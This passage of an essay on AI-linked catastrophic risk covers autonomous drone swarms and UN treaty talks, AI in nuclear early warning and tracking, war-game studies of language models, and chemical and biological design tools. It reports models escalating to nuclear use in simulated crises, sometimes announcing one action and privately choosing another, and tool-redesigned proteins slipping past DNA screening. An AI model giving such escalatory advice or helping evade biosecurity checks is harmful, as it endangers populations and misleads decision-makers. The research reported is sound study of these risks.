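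The war in Ukraine also shows how optimistic that 50% is. Both sides have used millions of drones, and most estimates put military deaths since 2022 in the hundreds of thousands, from all weapons combined. Many drones miss, fail, lose their signal or attack equipment, and soldiers protect themselves with nets, jammers and dugouts. Civilians would have none of these protections at first, so the figures from Ukraine probably understate how deadly the same drones could be in a surprise attack on a city. But the figures also make it hard to believe that deaths would keep rising in proportion to the number of drones once people took cover.

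Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide as cases that need more research, and these seem more plausible than a worldwide attack. A government could kill a million people over months by sending drones from its own bases against a population with no air defences. However, the harm might stay within one country and so fall outside Maas and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophe.

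### Recovery, and what AI adds

A swarm of autonomous weapons could carry out a massacre with only narrow AI, and the scale of the massacre would depend on the number of weapons. Whether it could be an existential catastrophe depends mostly on whether the survivors could recover.

A single drone swarm attack would leave little behind that could keep harming survivors. A drone that has exploded is gone, and one with a flat battery is harmless apart from its explosive charge. Drones do not multiply in their victims as viruses do, and they would not leave fallout or fill the sky with soot as a nuclear war would. Even an attack that killed hundreds of millions would leave most farms, power stations and roads intact. The philosopher and futurist Alexey Turchin, whose work Maas and colleagues discuss, thinks swarms could become a global catastrophe only if more advanced technologies such as AGI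 arrived late, drones became extremely cheap, defences lagged behind, and militaries adopted swarms as strategic weapons. Even then he considers an existential catastrophe unlikely, though swarms could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war.

To cause extinction with drones, someone would have to keep making them and sending them after survivors in remote places. The factories would need mined materials, engineering and electricity, which all depend on people the drones would be killing. Only machines that could run the whole chain of production would remove this obstacle, and they would need the same broad abilities as Critch and Krueger's self-replicating machines.

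A permanent tyranny is the more serious possibility. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that dictators depend on supporters who can abandon them. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides during an uprising and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell within days. An army of drones that always obeyed their owner could not change sides. But the drones would still need mechanics, programmers and suppliers, who could refuse to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the dictator automating the bureaucracy as well as the army. Replacing all these people would take much more than weapons that recognise targets, so drones alone are better described as a risk factor for permanent tyranny than a sufficient cause.

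AI changes mass killing mainly by removing the need for people to do the killing. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed at least half a million people in about 100 days, mostly without advanced weapons. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the killing. The organisers had to recruit, threaten or persuade them, and each could in principle have refused, hidden a neighbour or warned somebody. A drone swarm would need a much smaller group willing to build and launch it. It would also let a government attack abroad without risking its own soldiers, which might make wars easier to start.

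AI that chooses targets adds much less for an attacker who already has nuclear weapons, because one bomb can kill a city's population without it. Maas and colleagues think the use of AI around nuclear weapons has significantly more potential to cause a global catastrophe than drone swarms do.

### Talks on a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

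States have disagreed even on how to define autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the usual description of them as weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require all three abilities, warning that a looser one might cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could let some weapons escape the rules.

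On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the parts of the text that describe what these weapons are, affirm that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restrict weapons that cannot comply.

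However, Human Rights Watch reports that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text. The final version omits references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August the ICRC had called the requirement for predictable and reliable weapons essential. The final version also covers only international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and not human rights law, which would apply if police used the same weapons.

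Governments disagreed about what the text should lead to. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting held the following week, where Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute but still wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiating a treaty. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. China and the United Kingdom welcomed the text and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. Turkey had already insisted, in the experts' closing session at the UN, that the text created no new legal standards and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

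The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva that ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Despite its heavy use of drones, Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

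The compromise gives the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Conference president Julien Thöni said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate refers to developing an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty remained open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Together with Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, it had asked for a one-year deadline to negotiate a protocol.

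The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and pointed out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. If the experts fail again, supporters could take the matter to the Assembly, which does not need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN. Bruun and colleagues note that the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were negotiated outside the UN. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, so an autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way might leave out the countries best able to build large swarms.

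The talks have mostly concerned whether a weapon can obey the laws of war, and have paid little attention to how many people a large number of such weapons could kill. An ICRC proposal would address swarms directly by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC argues that weapons designed to target people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. The prohibition would cover every drone in Aguirre's calculation and in the hangar, but the draft that went to the experts in August did not include it.

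A ban on weapons that attack without human approval would be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but a drone that needs a person's approval to attack may look exactly like one that does not. A government could store a million legal drones and change their software when it wanted to use them.

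## Nuclear early warning, tracking and decision support

Nine governments can already destroy cities with nuclear weapons, so AI could contribute to a catastrophe just by making a launch more likely. It wouldn't have to make the large scale of the harm possible, as it would in a drone swarm attack. Software could raise the risk of a launch by falsely reporting an attack, locating the weapons a country relies on for retaliation, or giving leaders bad advice in a crisis.

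### Deterrence and second-strike capability

Deterrence means dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening to retaliate. A nuclear threat is credible only if the country has second-strike capability, meaning it would still have usable weapons after an attack. Missiles in fixed silos no longer guarantee this, because modern weapons are accurate enough to hit the silos. Nuclear powers therefore also put missiles on submarines and on vehicles that keep moving, as Geist and Lohn (2018) explain in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

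Mobile nuclear forces are hard to eliminate. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 90% chance of destroying each one. On average ten survive, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is about 1 in 38,000. If the enemy's chance rises to 99% per launcher, only one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is 37%. An attacker needs nearly perfect tracking before a first strike looks safe, but the targeted country may start to fear a strike long before tracking is that good.

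Suppose a country's leaders think there is a probability p that an enemy is about to start a nuclear war, and that otherwise there will be peace. Let F be the damage they expect their country to suffer if it strikes first, and S the damage they expect if the enemy does. The expected damage is F if they strike first and p × S if they wait, so striking first does less damage only if p is greater than F/S. When both sides have secure second-strike forces, a country suffers about as much whoever starts the war. F/S is then close to 1, and leaders would have to be almost certain of an attack to justify striking first. If striking first would halve the damage, they need only be more than 50% sure. Real leaders have other reasons not to start a nuclear war, but this simple model shows why stability depends on each side believing that its own weapons would survive.

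### False warnings

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the system classed as the glow of rocket engines.

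*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) calls the Petrov incident the most prominent public example of a machine error nearly triggering nuclear war. It is uncertain how close the error came to doing so, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors would also have seen that the radar showed no missiles. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at a time of severe tension between the United States and the Soviet Union. Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, did not use machine learning, so the danger of false warnings existed before modern AI.

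The probability that an alarm is real depends on how common attacks are as well as on how good the sensors are. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it would detect one real attack and give about ten false alarms. Only one alarm in 11 would be real, or about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

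P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 1) ÷ (0.00001 × 1 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09

The figures are invented, but they show how much the meaning of an alarm can change.

| Chance of attack per day | Chance of false alarm per day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

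Better software can make an alarm much more trustworthy, and so can a crisis, because an attack is then more likely. Leaders who would strike first if they were more than 50% sure of an attack would ignore the original system's alarm in peacetime but act on it in the crisis, even though about one alarm in 11 would still be false.

Image recognition could detect launches faster than people can. It might also make fewer mistakes, but that would be hard to prove. To be 95% confident that a system gives false alarms on fewer than one day in 10,000, engineers would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They could shorten the test by replaying old satellite recordings, but none of those shows a nuclear attack. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, and that an enemy might hack or deceive it. Test flights and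 space launches would help the software learn to recognize a single rocket, but not hundreds launched together.

AI could also weaken the protection that comes from having separate sensors. If satellites and radar each gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and their faults were unrelated, both would do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. A program that combined their data into a single verdict might have one flaw that made it misinterpret both.

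### Automation bias

People often trust a machine over their own judgement or other evidence, a tendency called automation bias, which can weaken the obvious safeguard of keeping an officer like Petrov in charge. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a monitoring task in which some participants had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid and others had none. Horowitz recounts that the participants without the aid did better. Those who had it missed events that it did not flag, and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct.

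The participants were not early-warning officers, who can train for years to question an alarm, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiment is good evidence that a human check can fail, but it doesn't show how often a trained officer would fail. Horowitz also gives a military example from 2003, when false confidence in a Patriot air-defence system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly attacks on friendly aircraft. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI are especially likely to trust it too much, which suggests that better training would help.

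Greater reliability may make the problem worse in one way. A system with one false alarm in 10,000 days would produce one about every 27 years, so most officers could finish their careers without seeing one. Drills can include simulated failures, but an officer in a drill probably knows the missiles aren't real.

A government could also take the officer out of the process. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviet Union considered a system nicknamed "Dead Hand", which would have launched the surviving missiles automatically after an attack if it could not contact the political leadership. The Soviets apparently chose a version called Perimetr instead, which would give officers in the field the authority to launch. Horowitz notes that accounts differ on how Perimetr worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

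Horowitz doubts that governments will fully automate early warning, because militaries want systems that work and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a war escalates. He expects the temptation to automate to be strongest where a government doubts that its weapons would survive an attack, and suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. A country confident that its submarines would survive can wait and check an alarm. Anything that undermines this confidence therefore makes automation more attractive and a false alarm more dangerous.

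### Tracking launchers and submarines

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must find it and track it until a weapon arrives. Drones and satellites can supply images, and recognition software can pick out the launchers. Other software can combine the images with radar and intercepted radio signals (sensor fusion) so that the attacker doesn't lose a launcher when it drives under trees. Each of these programs can be narrow. They do much the same work as the software that finds lorries for an attack drone, but over a whole country.

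Even an exact sighting of a mobile launcher soon goes out of date. A launcher driving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 5 km of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 79 km². Geist and Lohn report a RAND model in which an attacker using submarine-launched missiles that take ten minutes to arrive would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones to cover each moving target, so 100 launchers would require 300 to 500 warheads. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could cover each launcher with one or two warheads. Even conventional weapons might be enough if they could arrive within a few minutes.

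Geist and Lohn worry most about the conventional option, because a government can threaten a conventional attack much more credibly than a nuclear one. A country that sees such weapons gathering near its borders may conclude that it must fire its missiles before they are destroyed. The attacker is under pressure too, since its chance to destroy the launchers might last only minutes.

Submarines are harder to find, but a country may have fewer of them at sea. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy that could reliably follow it would threaten Britain's entire second-strike capability. Horowitz describes proposals to place sensors in narrow passages that submarines must cross, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. He also mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Navy programme that sought to use machine learning to track submarines better than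 people can.

Geist and Lohn argue that tracking software can be destabilising merely by seeming capable, and that software that nearly works might be more dangerous than software that works. If a rival appears able to find most of a country's launchers, the country can't be sure that enough would survive an attack, and it can't inspect the rival's software to check. It might then plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, without waiting for the first explosion. Its safety would then depend on an early-warning system that could be wrong.

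Russian leaders seem to have had fears of this kind. Geist and Lohn describe a Russian debate about whether mobile missiles could survive American tracking, and link it to Russia's renewed investment in large silo-based missiles, which it would probably have to launch before an attack destroyed them. Russia also developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean and steer around defences on its own. Both choices show how a government can respond to a suspected threat with weapons that frighten its rivals. A government might also attack before a rival's tracking improves, though this is one case of the wider problem of preventive war.

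### Reasons to doubt that AI can find everything

An attacker planning a disarming strike needs to know where all the launchers are at the same moment. Software that could locate each of 100 launchers 99% of the time might still usually be missing at least one. Horowitz adds that the attacker must then send the positions to its weapons and wait for the weapons to arrive, while the other side moves and tries to hide its launchers. Most leaders would hesitate to attack when so much could go wrong.

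Underwater drones are small, with little room for batteries and sensors, and communication through seawater is difficult. Horowitz thinks continuous tracking of missile submarines would need so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as better AI.

A country hiding its forces can use AI too. Small changes to an image, sometimes invisible to people, can make recognition software mislabel it. At the 2017 RAND workshops behind Geist and Lohn's report, one group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought that countries could prevent this by deceiving the software. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, but an attacker still can't be sure whether a system that seems to have found the forces has only found convincing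 decoys.

These doubts give an attacker more reason to hold back than they give a defender to relax, because the attacker's leaders need confidence in a long chain of technologies, while the defender's leaders have to consider what will happen if that chain works even once.

### How AI could make deterrence more stable

The same technologies could reduce the danger. A missile launched from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and software that recognises it sooner would give leaders more time to think. Fewer false alarms would also make it safer for a government to rely on early warning. Geist and Lohn suggest that better intelligence might reassure allies, eventually allow smaller arsenals and make it harder to prepare for war in secret.

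That outcome would need favourable conditions, as they admit. Rivals would need similar access to intelligence, because a country that could see less than its enemy would feel more vulnerable. Rivals would also need peaceful intentions and good reasons to trust their systems. A government confident that it could predict exactly when its enemy would escalate might take provocative steps that uncertainty would otherwise discourage.

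The stabilising argument is strongest for early warning. The United States and Russia are each safer if the other's warning system gives fewer false alarms. Better tracking does not benefit both sides in this way, because a country becomes less secure when another can find its submarines. Geist and Lohn therefore propose that countries agree not to place weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of each other's mobile launchers. Inspectors would probably find it easier to check where missiles are than what a program can recognise.

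The danger may also change as people gain experience. Horowitz expects users to trust a new AI system too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. Trusting it too little is also dangerous, because officers who dismissed a good system might ignore information that would have exposed a false alarm. Participants in the RAND workshops agreed that the riskiest period comes just after AI makes something new possible. A technology that makes nuclear war less likely in the long run could therefore make it more likely for several years.

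### Language models in simulated crises

Narrow software can detect missiles and track launchers, but advising a leader on whether to escalate requires some understanding of military power, domestic politics and what an enemy believes. Recent experiments have tested general-purpose language models in this role.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. If a player chose a nuclear-level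 action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an "accident" would replace it with a more extreme one.

The most widely reported figure is 95%, but accounts differ on what it measures. Payne uses it for two different results, each corresponding to 20 of the 21 games. Payne set four thresholds using the options' numerical values, which were hidden from the models.

| Threshold | Examples of actions | How often games reached it |
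|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 and above) | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, moving them forward, a test explosion | At least one side in 100% of games, both sides in 95% |
| Tactical use (450 and above) | A limited nuclear strike on a military target | 95% of games |
| Strategic threat (850 and above) | Targeting major cities and demanding surrender | 76% of games |
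| Strategic nuclear war (1000) | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | Three times, twice by accident |

King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), includes both meanings. Even the figure for tactical use is ambiguous. Threats against cities rank above a limited nuclear strike, so a game could apparently pass the threshold for "use" without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. The share of games with a nuclear attack may therefore be below 95%.

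None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint and lost all its games against other models. When it knew that the game would end on a certain turn, it escalated much further and won 75% of its games. A test without a deadline would therefore have made it look far safer than it was.

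The rules probably encouraged some of this aggression. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Losing forces weakened a country, but civilian deaths carried no separate penalty. In one scenario, the instructions also told both players that hesitating meant total annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action, so a model that escalated there may just have been following instructions. There were no human players for comparison, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

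In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that experiments in which models play each other should not be treated as war games, because war games are meant to study how people make judgements under pressure and these experiments provide information only about models. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials discuss their doubts in private, where developers can't collect them.

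This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict what human leaders would do, but a weaker one to using them to judge models as advisers, because there we want to know how the models themselves behave. If Panda and Reddie's explanation is right, officials have another reason for caution, since an adviser trained mostly on public threats could overestimate how willing governments are to carry them out.

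### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with separate questions instead of a continuing game. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country receiving the advice and some of the wording, then asked each model every version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

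In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time. Payne's figure of 95% is much higher, partly because it counts whole games rather than single answers. His games averaged nearly 16 turns, with two players choosing on each turn. If each of 32 choices independently had a 2% chance of resulting in nuclear use, about 48% of games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from Payne's scoring rules and deadlines, from threats counted as use, or from one escalation leading to another.

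For an adviser, the inconsistency of the answers may matter more than the average rate. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some occasions and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked once would receive a confident explanation of one answer and would not know that asking again might produce a different one. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

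The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some differences in advice could be appropriate. They also had no human answers for comparison, and the multiple-choice format excluded much of what an adviser could suggest, such as negotiating with conditions.

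An enemy could also try to manipulate an AI adviser. Geist and Lohn describe tampering with its training data, hacking the information it receives, or finding a pattern of missile launches that it would wrongly classify as safe. Their adviser might be a narrow program that had mastered military war games. Some workshop participants doubted this was possible and thought a program able to judge nuclear escalation better than people would have to outperform them generally. The models tested by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues are all general-purpose, so a nuclear war caused by these models' advice would not be a narrow-AI scenario.

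### Military use and promises of human control

Armed forces are already adopting such models for other work. In March 2025 the US military chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project that uses AI agents to help staff plan operations. That July the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In early 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The newspaper also reported that the command responsible for the Middle East was using Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. These reports do not show how much Claude's answers influenced commanders, and they do not concern nuclear decisions.

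Scale AI also has an interest in how people see the risks, since four of the benchmark's seven authors work there. But the benchmark's results reflect poorly on AI advisers, and its authors say they do not endorse using language models to make nuclear decisions. Payne says nobody proposes this. The more realistic concern is that a model would summarise the intelligence or draft the options before a leader saw them.

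According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having such weapons. The United States, Britain and France jointly committed to this in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. The United States went further in its 2022 policy, promising human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use.

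In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt resolution 80/23 on the risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The vote shows wide concern, but such resolutions are not legally binding, and only nuclear-armed states can change how they control their weapons.

A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it does not ensure that the person deciding has accurate information or time to question it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a satellite warning of a US missile attack to be false in 1983, would still have been a human in control if he had believed it. A stronger commitment would require separate systems, one of them without AI, to each warn of an attack before anyone could recommend a launch, though foreign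 governments would struggle to verify compliance.

### Whether a nuclear war would be existential

Narrow AI is enough to produce a false warning of attack, or to track a rival's nuclear forces so well that the rival attacks out of fear. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch. The scale of the harm comes from the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, about nine-tenths of which belong to Russia and the United States.

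Food shortages would be the main obstacle to recovery. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Other researchers expect less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere, which would make the famine milder. Even on Xia and colleagues' estimate, more than 2 billion people would survive, many more than humanity would need to repopulate the Earth. The war could still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never rebuilt an industrial society.

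In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a median probability of 4% that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and 0.074% that they would cause extinction. Nuclear specialists gave 8% and 0.55%. Dividing the medians suggests, very roughly, that about 2% of such catastrophes would end in extinction by the superforecasters' estimates, and about 7% by the specialists'.

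AI is a risk factor rather than a separate cause, because it only changes these probabilities. If it raised the superforecasters' 4% to 5%, it would add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that killed at least 800 million people, which amounts to at least 8 million expected deaths. It would add less than 0.02 points to the risk of extinction, so someone concerned only with extinction could reasonably rank this problem far below misaligned AGI.

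## Chemical and biological design tools

Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large factories, but a disease can spread without either because it copies itself in the people it infects. In principle, a small group could therefore start a global catastrophe. The added risk from AI depends on how much it would help such a group.

### More attackers or worse attacks

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two ways that AI could help people cause biological harm. Language models could increase the number of people able to cause harm by explaining existing knowledge to beginners and suggesting what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Biological design tools could increase the worst harm a skilled group could cause by helping to create proteins, and perhaps one day whole organisms, not found in nature.

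In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people have the skill to start an outbreak, and the worst outbreak any of them could start would kill a million people. Language models might increase the number of people with that skill to 10,000 without making the worst outbreak any deadlier. Design tools might raise the worst death toll to 100 million, but only for people who already have the skill. If both happened, 10,000 people could each start an outbreak that kills up to 100 million.

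The history of biological weapons suggests that lack of skill has stopped some people from making them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried in the 1990s. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant methods but still failed, and Sandbrink thinks an AI laboratory assistant might have helped him. How much it could have helped depends on the tacit knowledge involved, which is know-how that people rarely write down. A language model may be able to describe an undocumented adjustment to a method, but it can't give a beginner manual skill.

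The Soviet Union and Iraq struggled to coordinate large teams of weapons scientists in secret. If AI did more of the work, the teams could be smaller and easier to coordinate secretly. The United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but left them out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. If design tools made such weapons more predictable, governments would have less reason to avoid them.

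Design tools are narrow systems, even though officials class some of them, such as Evo 2, as general-purpose. Sandbrink's distinction therefore lets us compare fairly directly how narrow and general AI could help someone who means harm. He called the risks "largely speculative" in 2023, but researchers have since tested parts of both claims.

### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery program

In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery software. Its program, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and scores how likely each is to have a desired effect. The company normally uses toxicity data to avoid dangerous side effects, but Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins had the program look for molecules similar to the nerve agent VX.

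According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, MegaSyn produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. The candidates included VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic than VX.

Urbina and Ekins did not make or test any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted, or whether anyone could manufacture them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, objected that in past programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly proved impossible in practice.

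Even accurate predictions would add little for most attackers, because the known nerve agents are deadly enough. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack injured thousands of people and killed more than a dozen, far fewer than sarin's toxicity would suggest. Chemicals don't reproduce, so killing ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as much of the agent. The study is good evidence that someone can easily turn a narrow medical model to designing poisons, but it doesn't show that chemical weapons are a likely cause of global catastrophe.

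### Gaps in DNA screening

A laboratory needs DNA to turn a genetic design into a physical protein or organism, and can order it from specialist companies. Many use software to check whether an order resembles a known toxin or pathogen. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that protein-design tools could rewrite a dangerous protein so that it no longer resembled the original but might still work. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

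Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used computers to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and thousands passed through the screening software undetected. The team then worked with DNA companies and software makers to fix the software. GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. An independent non-profit organisation now decides who may see the study's sensitive data.

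Nobody made the proteins in this study either, so some or most of the variants that escaped detection might have been harmless. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* quotes the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, who praised the work but said laboratory tests would be hard to arrange because treaties against biological weapons might forbid them. The study also dealt with proteins such as toxins, which don't spread from person to person, so the gap it found concerned poisoning more than pandemics.

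Suspicious orders seem to be rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, told WBHM that the company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. This is some evidence that few people try to buy DNA to cause harm, but it excludes orders that nobody recognised as suspicious, and Twist has a commercial interest in DNA sales being seen as safe.

### Working viruses designed by a model

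Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory, went further and built the bacteriophages their models designed. These viruses infect bacteria and cannot infect people. King, Driscoll and colleagues released the study, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, in September 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026.

Stanford and Arc Institute scientists used their models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design whole genomes similar to that of ΦX174, a well-studied virus of the bacterium *E. coli*, which they used to guide the models. The models learn patterns in genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. A genome is harder to design than a single protein because all its genes have to work together. The Decoder's *Stanford and Arc Institute scientists used AI to design new viruses* (2025) reports that the team made 302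 of the designs and that 16 of them, about 5%, produced working viruses. One used a packaging protein from a distant relative of ΦX174. The new viruses also overcame bacteria that had become resistant, so the method might eventually help to treat infections that antibiotics cannot.

This is the strongest evidence so far that design tools can create something that works and that evolution has not produced. But the viruses were more than 90% similar to known ones, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* And 95% of the designs failed, though the team could find the ones that worked by putting hundreds of them on bacteria and seeing which bacteria died. Nobody has a comparable way to test how well a new virus would spread between people. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* correctly says that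 the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

### A trial with 153 novices

The evidence on language models comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial split 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

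From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to work out for themselves which supplies they needed. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

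| Success on all three central tasks | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Both groups did much worse than anyone had predicted, and the language models made no significant difference. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The models were particularly unreliable on the DNA task, where they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice the errors.

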